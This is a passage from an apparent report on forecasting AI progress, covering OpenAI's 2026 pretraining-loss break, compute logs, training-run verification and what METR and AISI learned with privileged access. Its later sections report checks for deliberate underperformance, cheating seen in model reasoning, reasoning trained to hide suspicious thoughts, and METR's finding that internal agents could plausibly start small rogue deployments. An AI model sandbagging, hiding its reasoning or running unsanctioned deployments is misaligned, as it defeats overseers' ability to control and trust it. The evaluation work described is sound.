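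A steady increase in compute can't explain the break, because scaling laws predict that loss will fall more slowly as it approaches its floor. In the first worked example, where E was 0.50, a given increase in compute lowers the loss only three quarters as much at a loss of 0.80 as at 0.90. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods) has to grow more than nine times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Something must have changed in OpenAI's spending, its methods or its measurements.

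AI may have begun to speed up the research that makes training more efficient, in which case the new rate might continue or even increase. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase took the figures as further evidence that progress was accelerating and would probably continue to.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a less dramatic explanation on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which leaves enough time for a large training run of three or four months. OpenAI could have fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary research and then used computing power that it already had. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation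 that others have to beat.

A rough calculation shows that gw's explanation is numerically possible. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or nearly twice as efficient each year. Two years of saved-up research would then make training about 3.5 times as efficient.

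Under the invented scaling law with a floor of 0.50, going from a loss of 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 16 times as much effective compute. After two years of better methods, OpenAI would still have needed training runs about 4.5 times as large, or about 10 times as large with a floor of 0.60. Either increase is plausible for a company that had put off scaling for two years. The calculation can't show that gw is right, because it relies on an invented law and on efficiency gains that Patel and Han measured in very small runs, but it does show that the loss figures alone can be explained without any help from AI in the research.

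The earlier data also fit gw's account. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. METR's slow trend line for 2022 to 2025 averages a large step and a long flat stretch, and another step after that stretch would not be very unusual.

GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, already had a loss of about 0.876. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.5's was about the same in 2026, so part of the drop in loss after February only brought OpenAI's newer models back to a level it had reached a year earlier. In 2025, OpenAI could train a better base model than the ones behind most of its products. Released models show what the company chose to sell, and the cost of running a very large model affects that choice.

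Anthropic's curve helps a little in choosing between the explanations. Both companies had AI tools for research, so if these tools caused most of the break, it should appear at both. Anthropic's figures do show a break, but a weaker one. The most likely explanation is a lot of catching up at OpenAI and a smaller speed-up at both companies, which would favour the middle forecast in the table or one somewhat earlier. We can't estimate the size of the shared speed-up from two noisy series.

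### Could the measurements be misleading?

Some of the break might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Different models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total loss of 225. If a later model predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 225 tokens, its average loss will be 1.00, so it will look worse with no change in ability. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the loss figures understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the flat stretch before 2026 was less flat than it looks. Reporting the loss per character would remove the problem.

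The researcher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its set of test code is small. Ord also noted that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text. Patel and Han similarly avoided comparing models by loss, because a model has an advantage if its training data is more like the test text.

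Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that this worry may be exaggerated. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on three mixtures of text, made up of web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The three measurements agreed closely, and using code made little difference to the results. But these mixtures were broad and came from public sources, while OpenAI's test is one company's code. Individual datasets in Ivanov's study also didn't always agree as closely as the mixtures did.

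### Why do capability scores show no matching break?

If OpenAI's models really became much better at prediction in 2026, their test scores might also have started to rise faster. METR found no break in the trend at that time in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% increase in the ECI's growth rate to April 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely moving.

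Reinforcement learning explains much of the earlier mismatch. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the loss of several OpenAI models beside their results on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models had the same loss. The differences were smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

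The absence of a break in 2026 is harder to explain. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI was 10 points higher. If every further drop of 0.028 added another 10 points, going from 0.876 to 0.8 would add about 27 points. The Epoch AI frontier trend that Ivanov cites is 16.6 points a year, so this would be about 1.6 years of progress on top of any gains from reinforcement learning. No jump of that size appeared. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 also differed in other ways, so the lower loss may not account for all 10 points, and the same drop in loss may add fewer points when loss is already lower.

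METR researchers proposed another explanation in a short note on December 5. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason longer, and improving this skill can raise test scores even if the base model hardly changes. Neither capability index limits how much models write. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from this skill in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, while overall capability rose at a steady rate. Techkoll notes that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

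The explanation is testable. If METR's researchers are right, OpenAI's recent models should have improved unusually fast on questions they have to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off. But forecasters can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6.2 through the ordinary API, so OpenAI would have to run the test itself or give them special access.

An index of the best model from any company may also hide changes at individual companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the ECI trends by company and finds that OpenAI's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's acceleration was simply the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. If so, some forecasters have mistaken a one-time change in training for the effect of AI coding agents on research. The data for each company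 are sparse, but a forecaster should at least compare OpenAI's loss with OpenAI's own scores before looking at the whole industry.

Ivanov's study gives a rough idea of how much a forecast based only on loss would miss. Among the 19 open-weight models, a linear formula based on loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came with no improvement in loss. Ivanov isn't sure this holds for closed models. If it does, a forecaster needs both a loss curve and a separate estimate of progress after pretraining.

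### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits, defined partly by loss, and stay below each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to basing limits on loss. These objections also affect how far forecasters can rely on published loss curves.

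凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The table above shows this problem, and forecasters can handle it by using a second measure.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could evade a limit very easily, by changing their training or the format of the test in ways that worsen the loss without making the model less capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. Companies have little reason to do this while loss figures are used only for research. Once a limit depends on them, a flat loss curve might mean that progress has slowed or that a company is manipulating the loss to avoid the limit. Outsiders couldn't tell which from the curve, so they would need enough access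 to the base models to measure the loss themselves.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. The shift would also mean that forecasters could no longer rely on the relationship between loss and ability seen in earlier models. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, even if every company obeyed it.

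Kaplan also wants companies to track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Overall capability is the second measure forecasters need, and the research speedup is directly relevant to the argument over the 2026 break.

### What would settle the argument?

METR's post discusses what additional data would help readers interpret the break. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) says he would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute in place of release dates. That would show whether OpenAI got lower losses by training larger models or by training them better. The other disagreements call for further records, most of which would fit in a small spreadsheet.

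| Record | What it would help settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute for each base model | Whether larger runs or better methods lowered the loss |
| Date when each pretraining run ended | Whether several older projects reached the public at once |
| Loss per character on several kinds of text | Whether tokens or a focus on code distorted the trend |
| Loss of base models that OpenAI never released | Whether the released models hid earlier progress |
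| Loss of small models trained with each quarter's methods | Whether research itself sped up |

The last record would best distinguish gw's explanation from a real acceleration. Suppose OpenAI trained a small model every quarter with the same compute and its latest methods. If the loss of these models fell steadily from 2024 to 2026, research had been progressing at its usual pace and OpenAI was late to use it in a large model. If most of the fall came in 2026, research probably did speed up. Davidson wants companies to publish data on the efficiency of their training methods at different scales, and guesses that they already measure this kind of progress every few months. Some methods only help in large runs, so the series should include at least two model sizes.

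## What do compute logs and research records add?

A loss curve shows how much better a company's models have become at predicting text, and a compute log adds how much computing the improvement took. Research records, such as staff surveys and data on how researchers spend their time, cover the work of finding better methods. With both kinds of record, a forecaster could estimate where past progress came from and how much of it the company can repeat.

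### What a useful log contains

A log should give the number format the chips used, as well as the chips, hours and purpose of each job. A chip does more operations per second with shorter numbers, so the format can greatly affect an estimate of the compute used. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of MedBERT, a small medical model, for which the estimate could change by a factor of four depending on such details.

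The log also needs to record utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The invented log below covers one quarter and assumes chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100.

| Purpose | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100,000 | 90 | 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
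| Reinforcement learning | 50,000 | 60 | 10% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Experiments | 80,000 | 90 | 20% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Serving users | 150,000 | 90 | 15% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

Reinforcement learning takes a third as many chip-days as pretraining here but does a twelfth as many operations. The model spends much of that stage generating attempts at problems, which uses the chips less efficiently. Even specialists are unsure how much less. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. A forecaster who sees only the bills could therefore badly misjudge the number of operations.

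Companies probably have most of this information already, because they need it to control costs and to reserve chips months ahead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says the main difficulty would be sorting the jobs by purpose, which software could do as researchers submit them.

### Two ways to count operations

The simplest estimate multiplies the entries in the log:

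operations = chips × seconds × operations per second × utilisation

For the pretraining run above, this is 100,000 × 7.776 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶. Suppose an outsider knows the number and type of chips, but only that the run lasted between 60 and 120 days at 30 to 50% utilisation. The answer could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 5.2 × 10²⁶. The largest training runs have been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), so that range covers about nine months of growth.

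The other standard estimate uses the model and its training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

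A forecaster with the records for both formulas can check one against the other. A model with 2 trillion active parameters would need about 26 trillion training tokens to account for 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company reports only 13 trillion, half the operations are unexplained. The run may have failed and restarted, or the log may be wrong.

Companies also have to decide what counts as training compute. A large model may generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. If the log lists data generation separately, forecasters can decide for themselves whether to count it.

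### How Epoch AI estimates compute from outside

Epoch AI prefers the formula based on parameters and tokens, because the hardware formula usually requires a guess about utilisation. Many companies don't publish the figures for either formula. Chan and colleagues note that several leading companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024.

In those cases Epoch AI can sometimes estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and then uses the curves to find the compute that would explain the model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

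Its database labels each estimate as confident, likely or speculative, which mean 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 in either direction, respectively. The table shows some estimates from its mid-2025 list of models that used at least 10²⁵ operations, a level at which some legal duties also begin.

| Model | Estimated operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens |
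| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and duration |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, hardware and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with related models |
| o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure | Probably above 10²⁵ |

Estimating training compute from a model's scores fails for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because they also use extra compute while they answer. Gemini 2.0 Pro came out later than the models used for comparison, so better training methods would have made its training compute look larger than it was. Epoch AI concluded only that OpenAI had very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

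Compute estimates based on benchmark scores also can't be used to study how capability depends on compute, one of the things forecasters most want to learn, because calculating them already requires assuming that relationship. Epoch AI advises leaving models with such estimates out of any analysis of this question, which removes many of the leading closed models.

Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing more precisely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It puts Google DeepMind at about 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab at 1.00 million and SpaceXAI at 0.62 million. Across the five companies, the widest interval has an upper bound 2.7 times its lower bound.

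Much of this is estimated from electricity use. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to convert power into chip counts by assuming that a company buys the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers. Suppose Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip in a year when OpenAI added 100 megawatts. The larger chip would account for 60 of those megawatts, so OpenAI would have added 40,000 of each.

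Forecasters can learn little about any one model from a company's total compute, though. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Over slightly later periods, the shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. The OpenAI figure excludes the trial runs that prepared for the final ones, so much of the remaining 90% still went to developing those models.

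The division of computing between research and customers is a little clearer. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on training models and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers. Denain and Wu took their figures for Chinese companies from stock market filings, and they say a lack of reliable spending data prevents them from covering more companies.

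### Did progress come from more computing or better methods?

Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If effective compute rose 15-fold in a year and the log shows that computing rose fivefold, better methods account for the remaining factor of three.

Outside estimates are too rough for this subtraction. Suppose the estimates for two models each have a 90% range of a factor of three either way, with independent errors. An apparent fivefold rise in computing could then be anything from 1.1-fold to 24-fold, so better methods might account for a 14-fold gain or none.

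The split between computing and methods matters most when one of them slows down. Computing depends on chips, electricity and money, while better methods depend on researchers and perhaps on AI that helps them. If a company stopped expanding its computing after a year of 15-fold combined progress, the next 15-fold gain would take two and a half years if methods improve threefold a year, but only a year and a half if they improve sixfold.

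Current estimates suggest that computing is growing somewhat faster than efficiency. The largest runs are growing fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. Patel and Han's very small training runs showed a gain of a little under twofold.

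These averages hide large differences between companies. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, an AI developer with far fewer chips than the leaders, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the operations. A forecaster who had Magic's compute log and an industry-wide scaling law would have expected a much weaker model. The fiftyfold figure depends on how efficiently DeepSeek trained its model, so it isn't a rate of progress.

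Some gains come from better methods and more compute together. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that adopts such a method benefits more from it when it uses more compute.

### Can the company repeat a jump?

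Reasoning models show why the split of compute between pretraining and post-training matters. Before they arrived, companies typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a company reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, and that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months.

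At first, this growth required relatively little additional compute. If pretraining takes 100 units and post-training takes one, two tenfold increases bring post-training to 100 units while the total only doubles. One more tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that the pace could last little more than a year. METR's researchers expected a slowdown for a similar reason, but it hadn't appeared by November 2026.

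Forecasters can't tell from outside why it hadn't. Companies' budgets may have grown enough to keep reinforcement learning expanding, pretraining may have taken over as the main source of progress, or companies may have found more efficient methods. A quarterly log with separate rows for pretraining and reinforcement learning would let forecasters distinguish between the first two explanations, and the model's results per unit of computing would give evidence about the third. Epoch AI had the same trouble explaining the earlier acceleration, because heavier reinforcement learning, visible reasoning and extra computing at answer time all arrived within a few months.

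Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview showed capability growing 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the breakpoint in the trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive. A compute log would have let outsiders check whether an unusually large training run also contributed, without revealing the research.

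However, a log restricted to final training runs could mislead forecasters into thinking that a company has retreated from scaling. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more computing in total to develop GPT-5. Its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Measuring how far AI automates AI research

If AI speeds up the search for better methods, past efficiency gains will be a poor guide to future ones. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking this, though several concern people's ability to oversee the research more than its speed. The ratings of ease and sensitivity below are theirs.

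| Metric | Does it need company records? | Ease | Commercial or other sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | No | High | Low |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | No | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage | Yes, and access to internal systems | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | No | High | Low to moderate |
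| 5. Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Partly | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Yes, or a survey of staff | High | Low |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Yes | Low to moderate | High |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Yes | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated research work | Yes | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
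| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Yes | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of performance | Partly | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12. How the company divides its computing | Yes, for more than rough estimates | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Computing as a share of research spending | Yes | High | Moderate |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Yes | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

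Forecasters would probably get the most from metrics 5, 8, 12 and 13. If a company gives a growing share of its computing to its own coding and research agents, while the share for customers stays level, AI is probably doing more of the research. If both grow together, the company may just be getting larger. Computing's share of research spending can also rise because chips have become more expensive or training runs have grown, so that share is hard to interpret without the breakdown of computing by purpose.

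Headcount is harder to use. A company might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their work, but the remaining human tasks could also become more valuable, and hiring could continue until automation is nearly complete.

Most of the metrics record automation that has already happened, and a small change in them can precede a large change in speed. Suppose AI does 90% of research work in almost no time. The remaining 10% limits the overall speed-up to 10 times. If AI then takes over half of the remaining work, the limit doubles to 20 times, although the automated share has risen by only five percentage points.

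Outsiders have tried to infer the speed-up from what companies publish. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) argues from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' output. Any such estimate depends on how much additional code increases output. In a simple model where output rises as the amount of code raised to the power *s*, an eightfold increase in code doubles output if *s* is one third, but raises it by only 68% if *s* is one quarter. Records of how researchers spend their time would help estimate *s*. METR later looked for more direct evidence inside Anthropic.

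### Can outsiders trust the logs?

Companies would collect most of these figures themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate automation because it fears government intervention, or overstate its efficiency to impress investors. They suggest that outside organisations check the results or collect the data themselves to a common standard.

Forecasters could check a company's total compute use without any new technology. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their cloud providers have separate records of the chip-hours, and electricity use provides another check. Neither source would reliably show whether a job was pretraining or an experiment. To check that, an auditor could pick jobs at random and inspect their code and output.

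*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a stricter system that would let governments check whether companies follow rules on large training runs. The chips' built-in software would occasionally store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights in the chip's memory. The company would keep a record of each run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. An inspector would take fingerprints from a random sample of chips, match them to the declared runs, and repeat parts of the training to confirm that the recorded data lead from one checkpoint to the next. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent companies from training on undeclared chips.

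Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a company used 5% of its chips for a hidden run, an inspector who checked 60 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was used for that run. Repeating a thousandth of a 90-day training run on the same chips would take about two hours.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this on small models. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tests whether particular data was used in a stretch of training, relying on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well for a short time after training on it. The paper's checks caught all the forgeries then known from earlier work on proving how a model was trained.

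Training runs are hard to repeat exactly because different chips round numbers differently, and the small differences accumulate. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) solved this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* by recording some of the rounding decisions. They exactly reproduced the training of a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on three types of Nvidia chip.

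Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm a training record without showing the inspector the data or weights, but they are very slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

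None of these experiments covered a run on 100,000 chips, or reinforcement learning, where the training data include the model's own attempts and the results of its tool use. The experiments tested whether a declared run was genuine, but not whether the company had declared every run. Shavit's solution for undeclared runs depends on the fingerprinting software and on tracking chips, which require cooperation from chip makers and governments that a forecaster can't arrange.

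Forecasters can accept weaker proof than a government would need to enforce a limit. An error of 20% in a training run's compute equals only about six weeks of growth at fivefold a year, and the same percentage error in every run wouldn't affect the estimated growth rate at all. A change in how the company categorizes its jobs could mislead forecasters more. If it moved its trial runs from "experiments" to "pretraining" halfway through the year, pretraining compute would appear to surge even though the total, the electricity bill and every individual job record were still correct.

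## What have evaluators with privileged access learned?

Between August 2025 and November 2026, METR and AISI published several assessments that drew on access ordinary customers don't have. Depending on the case, the evaluators had early access to models, full records of the models' reasoning, internal company data, or weeks of conversations with staff. Some of this evidence led them to conclusions that no outsider could have reached, and some only made them more confident in what public tests already suggested.

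### Test results and answers from the company

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and put the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. To check whether this was a fair measure or the model had underperformed on purpose, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" and used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. The review turned up many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

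In November 2025 METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. OpenAI answered questions about the model's expected capabilities, the pressures it had faced in training, how to elicit its best performance, and what tools and permissions it had. The answer about training matters because METR could learn very little from clean reasoning if the model had been trained to keep suspicious thoughts out of it. METR was relying on OpenAI's own assertions for these answers, but an outsider could not have done the check at all, because OpenAI's ordinary API hides the reasoning and only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

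METR also looked ahead in both evaluations. In the second, it extrapolated its time-horizon trend aggressively over the next six months and again concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It said it couldn't rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing.

These claims held up fairly well. On METR's later set of tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes. Doubling every 105 days, the horizon would reach about 13 hours in May 2026, when METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. However, METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up from about October 2025, a month before the second evaluation. A trend break was therefore probably already under way during that evaluation, and even full access to OpenAI's model would not have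 revealed it.

By June 2026, METR could no longer find the limits of a leading model with its own tests. It ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. The model also misread subtle instructions at times and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR (2026) judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

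The results were consistent with Mythos 5 being roughly on trend, but the tests couldn't rule out that it was much more capable. A small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported the conclusion that it was on trend. An outsider with only the same 38 tasks could have shown that the model was at least roughly on trend, but would have had less reason to believe it wasn't far more capable.

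### AISI's trends in hacking ability

AISI has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, some of them before release. At first it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* made aggregated results public for the first time and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

AISI has also revised its estimate of how fast AI hacking capability is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Those rates amount to 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth over a year. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the faster estimate is based on an 80% success rate, 2.5 million tokens per task, and models since reasoning models appeared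 in late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark the start of a new, faster trend.

Anyone who extended either trend would therefore have made too low a forecast, even with AISI's access. AISI mostly gained time. It made the February estimate internally, so the British government could know that the trend had steepened before the public did. After a model's release, an outsider with similar tasks and enough money could draw much the same trend line, although the model might refuse some of the hacking tasks.

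### Internal models at four companies

In early 2026, METR examined models that companies were using internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about the models' capabilities, how their staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

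METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether agents had the means to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make these highly robust against efforts to shut them down.

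METR couldn't have reached this conclusion about internal agents from public models, because a company's most capable internal model may be months ahead of any public one, and its staff may give that model permissions that no customer would. A forecaster can't use the public report to tell which company was ahead or progressing fastest, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons of the companies' capabilities.

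METR also wrote in the report that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. It gave no number or end date, so nobody can score the prediction precisely. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

Later evidence suggests that the prediction was probably right about the agents' growing ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat AISI's hacking trends that spring, and Mythos 5 did better still on METR's software tasks. dprkay (2026) noted in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI's own infrastructure was breached in July during an evaluation of hacking ability. But a breach is much less than a group of agents surviving attempts to remove it. Robustness also depends on the companies' defences, which may have improved too, and the combined effect of better agents and better defences remains unmeasured.

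### Anthropic's case that automated research was a low risk

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic gave METR additional private materials so that it could review this argument.

METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on private evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff on their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because it was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic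 had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The survey had 16 respondents. Even if all 16 had answered no to a question, as many as 17% of similar staff could still answer yes, at 95% confidence. A forecaster might care a great deal about them, because the people closest to a new capability may be the first to notice it.

METR accepted the conclusion mostly for reasons outside the Risk Report. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. An outsider could have used much the same evidence. Private access mattered more for finding the weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, such as the miscounted answer.

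METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all the work. This criticism turned out to be important, because by autumn METR believed that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, although AI was still far from doing the research alone.

### Eleven weeks of evidence from Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, including commercially sensitive details of its training and computing, so it lets outside evaluators see the information and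 publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants the evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

METR's most detailed findings come from an assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

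Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to. It therefore had less access to models than in the exercise with four companies, but far more information about one company. This was probably a good trade for a forecast, because the company's records covered the process that would produce the next few models, while another set of test scores would have helped METR judge only one.

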